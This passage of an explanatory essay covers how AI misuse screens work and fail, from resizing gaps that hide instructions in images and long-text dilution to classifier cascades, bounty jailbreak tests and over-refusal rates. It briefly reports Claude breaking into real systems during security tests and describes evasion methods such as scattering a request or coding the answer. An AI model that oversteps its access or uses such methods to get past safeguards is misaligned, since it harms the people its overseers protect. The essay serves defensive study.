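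### Checking what the model receives

A system can avoid most of these mismatches by converting each file once and giving the same converted copy to the screen and the model. In Lohn's experiment, a screen given Inception's 299-pixel version would have received the hidden picture and could have checked it like any other. Sharing one parser between a scanner and a program applies the same principle.

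If a small guard needs a smaller image than the target, shrinking the copy they share is much safer than shrinking the original. Going from 299 pixels to 224 shrinks each side by a factor of only 1.3, so even a fixed-width bilinear resizer uses every pixel. If the guard started from a 2,000-pixel original, as in Lohn's test, the same method would use at most about 5% of the pixels. The second conversion still removes some fine detail, such as small print that the target can read.

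For audio, a shared copy gives the screen the same channels and segments as the model. If the screen converts the sound to a transcript, it still loses tone and background noise. Activation probes come closer to the ideal of checking what the model processes, but only a company with access to the model's internals can run them.

Businesses that put their own screen in front of another company's model also have trouble accessing the converted input, because the provider converts it on its own servers after the customer's screen has finished. The customer can shrink each image to a size that the provider leaves unchanged, then screen and send that version, but this works only if the provider publishes its limits and keeps to them. A provider that changes its resizing software can reopen the gap without the customer noticing. Regularly testing a few harmless striped images would reveal such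 a change if the provider made the converted versions available.

A screen can misjudge an image even when it receives the same version as the model. Once an image has been shrunk, hidden instructions may look like ordinary text, and people have good reasons to upload pictures of text. A screen that blocked every image containing an instruction would reject recipes, homework and screenshots of error messages. Asking the user to confirm any sensitive action therefore remains useful.

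Checking only the converted copy of an image can fail on a photo-sharing site. Lohn describes how people could post images that automated censors judge harmless at a small size but that show other users something different at full size. Because the target is the human viewer, the site has to screen the version it displays or display the small version it screened. If it also sends uploads to an AI model that shrinks them, it needs to check both the displayed version and the one the model receives.

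## Screening outputs and whole conversations

If a screen wrongly passes a request, a check on the model's answer can still catch the mistake. Antivirus companies also had to look beyond a file's contents, because attackers control those contents and can easily change them.

### What antivirus makers added to file scanning

Padding has little effect on dynamic analysis, which runs a program and records what it does, because the padding never runs. A program inflated from 600 KB to 500 MB still contacts the same servers and changes the same files. However, many sandboxes skip large files, which removes this advantage. Software that monitors programs on the user's own computer is less affected by file size because it doesn't have to read the whole file first.

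Reputation checks look up how many of the antivirus company's customers have a file, when it first appeared, who signed it and where it came from. A padded copy of known malware is a new file with no history, which is itself a reason for suspicion. New programs from small developers have no history either, so these checks can flag them wrongly.

Cloud checks move part of the work to the antivirus company's servers, which can compare reports from many customers and run larger models than a laptop can. The company can also correct a mistake for everyone at once, as BlackBerry Cylance did on its servers in 2019. But a 500 MB file takes a long time to upload, so a cloud service that needs the whole file may have a size limit too.

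### Reading the answer as the model writes it

A chatbot's answer is the closest equivalent to a program's behaviour. A harmful request may arrive in a long document, a picture or a recording, but the sender wants a usable answer, and the padding stays in the request. A screen that checks only the answer doesn't have to find one passage among 30,000 words or account for how software shrank an image. Screening answers doesn't cover an AI agent that follows hidden instructions to send an email, which requires checking the agent's actions before they take effect.

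A sandbox can finish its work before the user opens a file, but people expect a chatbot's words to appear as the model produces them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that checks the answer as the model writes it. The system has one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer.

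In the last quarter of training, the developers scored the classifier on its highest estimate so far:

$$P_t=\max_{s\le t}p_s.$$

This matches real use, where an answer doesn't resume once it has been stopped. Harmless text after a harmful passage can't lower the maximum, just as appended bytes can't lower the values that MalConv keeps. Harmless text before the passage can still affect the estimates.

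The request classifier supports the answer classifier. Its training includes requests for answers in a code that nobody could understand without seeing the request.

A correct verdict is useful only if the software acts on it. In one case from Anthropic's tests, the classifier flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so the participant seemed to have defeated the system completely.

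### Training data from written rules

The classifiers learn from examples based on a *constitution*, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. Sharma and colleagues built the training data in five steps:

1. They wrote the rules. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
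2. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals.
3. Software varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known disguises.
4. A model wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including long ones and ones that developed over several turns of a conversation.
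5. The researchers added harmless requests and answers from outside contractors.

The permitted categories help keep the classifier from treating all chemistry as dangerous. When a new threat appears, developers can change a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

### Two tests of the 2025 system

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unrestricted model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's score.

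None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report succeeded on more than five. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

Universal jailbreaks matter because making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise can't tell which answers are wrong. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of ten independent steps, the chance of completing all ten would be $0.6^{10}\approx0.6\%$. The real chance could be higher, because someone who can get one answer may be more likely to get the next. Sharma and colleagues present their own version of this calculation only as an illustration.

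The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a chatbot nearly unusable. The grading also probably made attackers look more successful than they were, because some of the best-scoring reports relied on very long answers that earned points for volume instead of useful detail. On the other hand, participants were paid for reaching half the unrestricted level of detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

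In a random 10% sample of the participants' queries, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the request classifier let through.

The second test used automated attacks on a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content. The protected model blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

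Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but they had attacked a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

### Judging the request and answer together

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the design with separate classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material so that the request classifier didn't recognise it. They could also have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request.

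Such disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions under two of them, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This difference concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

A single *exchange classifier* replaced the two classifiers. It checks the request first, then checks the answer together with the request, in batches as the model writes. This design uses 50% more compute than the old one because a larger classifier now checks the answers.

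Reading the request and answer together could also bring back dilution, because the classifier then receives any long harmless document in the request, which an answer-only classifier would not. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers could use both kinds of classifier, but chose the simpler arrangement.

### Passing suspicious cases to a second stage

To reduce computation, the researchers added a smaller classifier as a first stage. Kramár and colleagues trace this idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in pictures, in which a fast first check rejected most candidates. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage instead of refusing them.

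The final version uses an activation probe as its first stage, which adds very little computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was harder because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat them as suspicious. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position $t$ a weight in training that depends on its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

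$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Harmless openings score low and get little weight, so the probe learns mainly from the passages that look most harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training discourages such errors.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores:

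$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The table compares the four designs. An attack is high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of eight weapons questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Screening cost, old design = 100 | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
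| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks. Even if the final system were no better, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

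The new architecture explains little of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper, but when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The final system also had a slightly higher refusal rate than the two designs before it.

No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, which used a small classifier and then a larger one. Experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so whether an attack is found depends partly on who tries.

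### What the first stage never passes on

A second stage can't catch an exchange that it never receives. If the first stage passes on a share $R_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second catches a share $R_2$ of those, the recall of the whole system is

$$R=R_1R_2\le R_1.$$

With $R_1=95\%$ and $R_2=98\%$, the system catches 93.1%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%. Developers can lower the first-stage threshold to send more to the second stage, but this increases the number of second-stage checks.

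In the two-classifier design, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. An unfamiliar attack might still score too low to reach the stronger classifier. According to the same paper, the first stage of OpenAI's biology safeguards checks whether the content is about biology. The topic is probably easier to recognise than harmful intent, but such a filter sends many ordinary biology questions to the second stage.

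Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a search of the company's own records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts that staff believed could have involved internet access. It missed one incident because the transcript wasn't in that set.

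Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude reviewed only 1.9% of the transcripts, so the search would have missed any incident that the first scan did not flag.

### When several layers fail together

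Adding a layer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose two screens check every input, either can block it, and they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of harmful inputs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two screens each miss 10% of harmful inputs and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of those inputs get through both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. If they always miss the same inputs, 10% get through, and the second screen adds nothing.

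Shared preprocessing can cause this kind of failure. If the same software truncates a prompt before sending it to two guard models, neither can flag anything after the cut, however different the models are. Similarly, if both guards receive the same shrunken image while the target model receives the original, neither can flag details lost in the shrinking. A probe on the target's activations avoids this problem. Checking the target's answer also helps, if the check doesn't depend on the same truncated prompt.

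Shared training data creates subtler overlaps in what classifiers miss. If the constitution leaves out a danger, every classifier trained on its examples may miss that danger. Cunningham and colleagues also trained their probe on scores from another Constitutional Classifier, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

In practice, the probe still made fairly different errors from the Haiku classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the best mixture using the test data, which can exaggerate the benefit, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

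Using a different kind of evidence therefore seems to reduce shared errors even when the training data is similar. These tests covered exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, though, and averaging probes for Gemini failed on inputs of more than 900,000. The results don't show whether the two layers would still fail separately at that length.

### Deployed filters in late 2026

AI companies have spent much of 2026 adjusting the balance between missed misuse and false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its filters sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the filters trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and catch some harmless requests. This rate isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the filters also covered cybersecurity.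 Switching models is less disruptive than refusing, since the user still gets an answer.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers one known technique and gives little indication of how the classifier would handle others.

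Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to limit false alarms. The company continued to block fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. The size of the reduction suggests that many earlier blocks had affected harmless work.

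Anthropic remained more cautious about cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. The filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they would still block some harmless uses while Anthropic worked on robustness and false alarms. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

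Anthropic also offers the same model with different filters. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. This helps researchers whose legitimate requests resemble misuse, but the company has to decide which organisations to trust.

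OpenAI also uses several layers, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed why evaluators need to test such layers separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that an early version with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in one misuse test, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them.

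The classifiers had been masking a weakness in the model's own training, so a test of the complete product would not have revealed it. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including SecureBio, access to its models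 similar to what its own employees have.

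## Which malware lessons hold for AI input screening

Researchers have studied padding in malware for longer than they have studied guard models, and some of the malware defences come with mathematical guarantees. The case for applying their results to AI systems has four premises:

1. An attacker can add content freely.
2. The harmful part must survive, or the attack stops working.
3. The screen sees less than its target.
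4. An attacker can keep testing until something gets through.

All four are roughly true of antivirus software. The second is the weakest for AI systems. A company that runs both the screen and the model can do something about the other three.

### Added text can change the answer

Bytes after the end of a program do nothing, so an attacker can add 500 MB of them without breaking the program. A language model, however, processes the whole prompt, and any part of it can affect the answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language models to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

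Padding a prompt is riskier for an attacker than padding a program. Thousands of words of filler may make the model less likely to carry out the request, and the provider can limit prompt length or charge by it.

But added text can also do things that padding in a file can't, because many guards are language models too. Chen and colleagues tested six guards on 320 long attack prompts that contained example conversations. One guard caught only 10.6% of them. For 88.1%, its reply contained no usable verdict, which the researchers attribute to the example conversations rather than to a failure to recognise harm. The guard caught every prompt when the researchers split the text into windows. An operator who treated an unreadable verdict as "safe" would have let most of these prompts through.

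### The harmful part can change form

A program's code determines what it does. Malware authors can disguise that code, but the computer must eventually run working instructions. The guarantees for non-negative weights and chunk voting depend on the stronger assumption that the original bytes stay in the file while the attacker adds others.

A prompt has no equivalent core, because its author can reword a request, translate it or spread it across a long text so that no single passage looks harmful. A guarantee against added content doesn't cover the scattered requests that got past Anthropic's older classifiers, because those requests never appeared in one recognisable piece.

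The attacker still needs a useful answer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scattered requests often became detectable once the model started to respond, because the response tended to reassemble the pieces. The second premise therefore applies better to the request and answer together than to the request alone, which supports screening them jointly. Even with joint screening, an attacker may settle for an answer in coded language.

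Context can make harmful-looking text legitimate. Suppose a parent pastes a threatening message that their son received and asks a chatbot what to do. A screen might reasonably flag the message on its own, but it shouldn't block the parent. Under a monotone screen, added text can never lower the score, so a threat that is above the threshold on its own stays above it inside the parent's request, or inside any news report, court judgment or novel that quotes it. This property suits malware screening, because no amount of added text makes a working virus harmless, but in prompt screening it would block lawful uses.

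Cybersecurity has the same problem on a larger scale. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common, valuable requests from defenders and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. Often the main difference is the user's purpose, which may not be stated.

But anyone can claim a good purpose. A screen that is more lenient when the context seems benign will let some liars through, but ignoring context would block honest people. Checking who users are, as Anthropic does before giving organisations access to Mythos, avoids relying on the text alone, but it excludes legitimate users who can't or won't prove their identity.

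### Reading less and computing less

A separate guard may receive only part of what the model it protects processes. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave three guards the same 100 harmful requests as ordinary text and as pictures of that text, without disguising the words. Two text-only guards blocked 100 and 81 of the requests as text, but none as pictures. A guard that could also read images blocked 99 in each form.

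The text-only guards also passed all 200 harmless picture requests. The software removed the image before calling the guards, so their verdict was the same for every picture. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "blindness rather than inaccuracy", and a more accurate text classifier would have done no better.

A screen can also receive the whole input and still lack the computing power to interpret it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If a prompt contains a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, a model that runs long enough to solve the puzzle can follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

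The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Related results cover filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Another result covers screens for answers when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, including some screens that run for longer than the model.

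Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's internals can't make the model safe. Their proof rules out a fast external filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show how well filters work on the models people use. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them.

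The theorem about fast filters does not apply to activation probes, because they reuse computation the target model has already done. The theorem is therefore a better argument for screening with the model's internals than for abandoning screening.

### Testing in private and in view

An attacker who installs antivirus software can test files against it on their own computer, and the maker may never know. Tests of a hosted AI system pass through the provider's servers, so the provider may notice them, especially if finding an attack takes many attempts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent research methods can fool ordinary classifiers in fewer than 1,000 queries, using only the classifier's responses. Anthropic's older two-classifier system took about 53,000 queries for each high-risk attack that testers found.

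Four of those attacks got answers to all eight test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers estimated that each took an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such attack against the system that judged requests and answers together, and it took 100 hours. A determined person can spend that long, but the provider has many chances to notice the attempts.

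Vassilev and colleagues list several ways to make repeated testing harder. A provider can limit the number of queries, return less information about each result, verify users' identities or ban accounts that appear malicious. They warn that restrictions on queries and results may also hinder beneficial uses.

Attackers can avoid being watched by practising on another system. The NIST guide describes a case in which researchers trained a copy of a commercial email filter and used what they learned to evade the original. Attacks developed on one system don't always work on another, as the tests on MalConv showed. But if an operator uses an open guard model, attackers can easily practise on the same model by downloading it.

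Limiting queries does little against an attack that works on the first try, and some attackers may need little practice. The guide also describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had used simple changes such as cropping and blurring, not the optimised changes that most academic papers study.

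### One company on both sides

The biggest difference in the defenders' favour is that a hosted AI provider usually controls the model, the software that converts its inputs and at least one of the screens, whereas antivirus makers rarely control the programs they protect. The provider can therefore change the screen and the model at the same time, and give both the same copy of an image or document. It can also limit the model's input to what the screen can examine, which no antivirus maker can do with Microsoft Word.

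Vassilev and colleagues warn that systems for detecting harmful prompts and answers may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. This can happen when the two share a design. If the monitored model's activations barely represent a harmful meaning, a probe on those activations may miss it too.

Businesses that build on someone else's model don't have this control, and neither do outsiders who want an independent check. Both are closer to the position of an antivirus maker. Ball and colleagues study external filters partly because many AI models are proprietary and outsiders can't audit them.

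### Rules for building a screen

*Screening should cover what the model receives.* Zhang and colleagues tested a model that often complied with the picture requests. Without a guard, 60% of its answers were harmful. With the two text-only guards, 59% and 61% were harmful, and with the guard that could read images, 2% were. An operator therefore needs to guard every format the model accepts or turn off the formats the guard can't read. Guarding every format adds cost and delay, while turning some off makes the product less useful.

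A screen should account for every part of the input, reporting "not examined" as well as "safe" and "unsafe". Otherwise a text-only guard will pass a picture it never received, and the log won't show the gap. For a document, the record should show which pages, images and attachments the screen scored. This takes extra engineering and produces many unimportant warnings. In two-thirds of the documents that the Laya classifier flagged as shortened, for example, the passage that mattered was still within the limit.

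Operators should decide openly what happens when an input reaches a screening limit. They can refuse the input, score the rest in windows, or pass it through and give the assistant fewer permissions. The assistant might then be able to summarise an unscreened file but not send an email afterwards. Limiting permissions follows the advice of Vassilev and colleagues to design some systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. Whichever option operators choose, they should tell users when the screen hasn't checked something.

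Publishing a scanning limit also reveals it to attackers, but secrecy offers weak protection if they can find the limit by testing. Researchers got past Gmail's scanner and several image services without knowing how they worked. An operator can tell users that a file is too long to check without publishing every setting.

*The aggregation rule should account for added content.* As someone adds harmless text, the average score keeps falling, but the highest window score stays the same. A rule that flags the input when any window scores too high therefore resists dilution. However, it can also flag a window that contains a threat without considering the next window, where a parent asks a question about that threat.

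One way to keep the benefit is to use the any-window rule only to flag passages, then run a second check on each flagged passage with its surrounding text. If the first check flags 30% of long harmless texts and the second wrongly blocks 5% of those, the system blocks 1.5% of long harmless texts. However, recall falls because the system blocks a harmful text only if both checks catch it. The second check also adds processing, since in this example it runs on 30% of long harmless texts. The surrounding text must be short enough to avoid bringing back dilution.

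### Rules for testing one

*Test by length, position and format.* Chen and colleagues used eight lengths and five positions for the harmful passage. An operator who repeated this in three formats, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs for each combination, would need

$$8\times5\times3\times200=24{,}000$$

tests for every version of the screen. Testing only the combinations that occur most often would cost less, but attackers are free to choose the others. The harmless inputs are necessary too. They showed that the text-only guards gave every picture the same verdict.

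Varying one input format at a time may not be enough for a model that accepts several. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have altered two kinds of input at once, and that defences accounting for changes to only one are unlikely to be robust.

Testers also need to give the guard exactly what it would receive in use. Zhang and colleagues tested one guard on 100 disguised requests per setup, and it blocked 28 to 30 of them. It blocked 98 when the test software gave it the plain request behind each disguise, which a deployed guard would never have. For a different defence, correcting this mistake reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 3.

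This error is easy to make. The researchers traced it to a published implementation that stored the prompt in a single field, so the software couldn't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the attacker wanted. Four other sets of test software had the same flaw.

Evaluators can also credit the guard with the model's own refusals. In one test, a model refused 91 of the 100 picture requests, although the text-only guard in front of it had blocked none. The two are easy to tell apart, because a guard that blocks a prompt returns a fixed message and the model never answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the same guard was responsible for 0% of refusals in one setup, 41% to 45% in another, and 99% in the third, though all three setups would have looked the same in a typical table of results.

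Screening systems should be retested after a fix, because fixing one weakness doesn't show that similar attacks will fail, as the response to Cylance's fix illustrated. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which attacks got past 10 methods of detecting manipulated inputs and another in which attacks defeated 13 defences. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it.

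Anthropic's experience supports retesting AI input screening even after it has done well in a test. Participants in the company's 2025 bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but later testing of the same basic design revealed two new kinds of attack. The first remedy, joint screening, made screening more expensive, so retesting has to cover cost and false alarms as well as attacks. Retesting also has to continue indefinitely, because a test shows only what particular people could find at a particular time.

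### Strict blocking and usable services

Even a well-designed screen will sometimes receive something it can't examine. Whether to block it depends partly on how likely it is to be harmful. Let $p$ be that probability, $H$ the harm from letting a harmful input through, and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less damage on average if

$$pH>(1-p)B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H}{B}>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

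If one in 10,000 unexamined inputs is harmful, blocking them all is worthwhile only if letting a harmful one through is more than 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may be true of help with a biological weapon but is unlikely to be true of an insult.

Supporters of strict blocking can object that $p$ isn't fixed. Once attackers learn that a service lets through anything over a certain length, they will send long inputs, and a previously harmless gap will become their normal way in. Supporters can also argue that wrongly blocking a document is usually easier to fix than releasing dangerous instructions, because the user can shorten the document and try again, but nobody can take the instructions back.

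One argument for tolerating some gaps is that blocking whatever is hard to screen would remove much of an AI assistant's value. People use these assistants to read long contracts, large collections of code and photographs of documents, and some would move to services with weaker screens or none. Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they set the thresholds for their probes.

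Other safeguards can also cover a gap. The model that refused 91 of 100 picture requests needed its guard much less than the one that gave harmful answers to 60%. An operator has to test a model without its guard to know how much it needs one.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the rule depends on the possible harm. Strict blocking makes most sense for requests about weapons and for agents that can spend money, send messages or change files. For a chatbot that summarises documents, passing an unexamined page with a warning may be reasonable. But the screen may have to scan the page to classify the request it contains. In that case, limits on what the model can do are easier to enforce than limits on what it can discuss.

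### What NIST's guide covers

The guide by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It is meant to give security specialists and AI developers a common vocabulary. It covers both predictive systems, such as malware classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. It lists the Cylance bypass among evasions that researchers demonstrated but that did not lead to real-world attacks.

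Its index has no separate entry for preprocessing gaps. An attack that exploits one in a malware classifier would come under "evasion", and an attack that exploits one in a chatbot would probably come under "prompt injection". These categories describe what the attacker does, so an operator can't learn from them whether the cause was a length limit, a resizing program or a guard that can't read images. Each of these needs a different repair.

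The guide also leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as a screen cutting off the end of an honest user's lease. The same flaw could help someone else hide a harmful request. Operators therefore need ordinary software testing as well as tests against attacks.

The guidance is voluntary. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends heavily on the application. It offers a way to think about the trade-off between blocking and tolerating gaps, but sets no threshold. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on accuracy and robustness together, since improving one often makes the other worse. They also note that most available defences are supported only by test results, not by proof. They still consider testing before release worthwhile, because closing the easier routes may make an attack not worth the effort.

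### Reporting a gap

In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher privately tells a product's maker about a flaw and allows time to fix it before publishing. Software companies have developed this practice over three decades. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that existing arrangements offer few precedents for many problems specific to machine learning.

Cylance was an early example of the difficulty, since Skylight didn't regard its bypass of Cylance as a software vulnerability and gave the company no warning. The CERT Coordination Center's note on the bypass has blank severity scores and no CVE number, the standard identifier companies use to track a software flaw. The note includes a statement from Cylance thanking researchers who "responsibly disclose vulnerabilities".

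The centre also warned that Skylight's method would probably reveal similar weaknesses in other products that rely on machine learning. When a weakness affects several companies' products, telling one company is not enough. *FLARE-AI* describes the same problem for AI models, where one flaw often affects several providers and all of them need time to respond.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a paper on how organisations test AI systems by attacking them, recommends centres that would pass each report to everyone affected. Companies and government agencies could subscribe to reports about a particular model or type of harm. The paper also calls for standard report forms, clear rules for testers and *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Without that promise, a researcher who sends thousands of prompts to find a gap may look like an attacker to the provider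 and lose their account.

Preprocessing gaps also raise the question of who should receive the report. A text-only guard and a model that reads pictures can each work as intended, but a gap appears when a business puts that guard in front of that model. The guard's developer can state which formats the guard covers, and the model's provider can publish how the model converts inputs, but only the business can repair its own system. There may be thousands of such businesses, too many to reach with a private warning.

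Publishing test data creates a similar conflict. Operators need long and varied examples to find weaknesses in their own screens, but attackers can use them too. Chen and colleagues call their findings "double-edged" and allow access to their test set only for safety research. Their code and overall results are public, so an operator can still learn that long inputs need testing and build a private test set from its own traffic.
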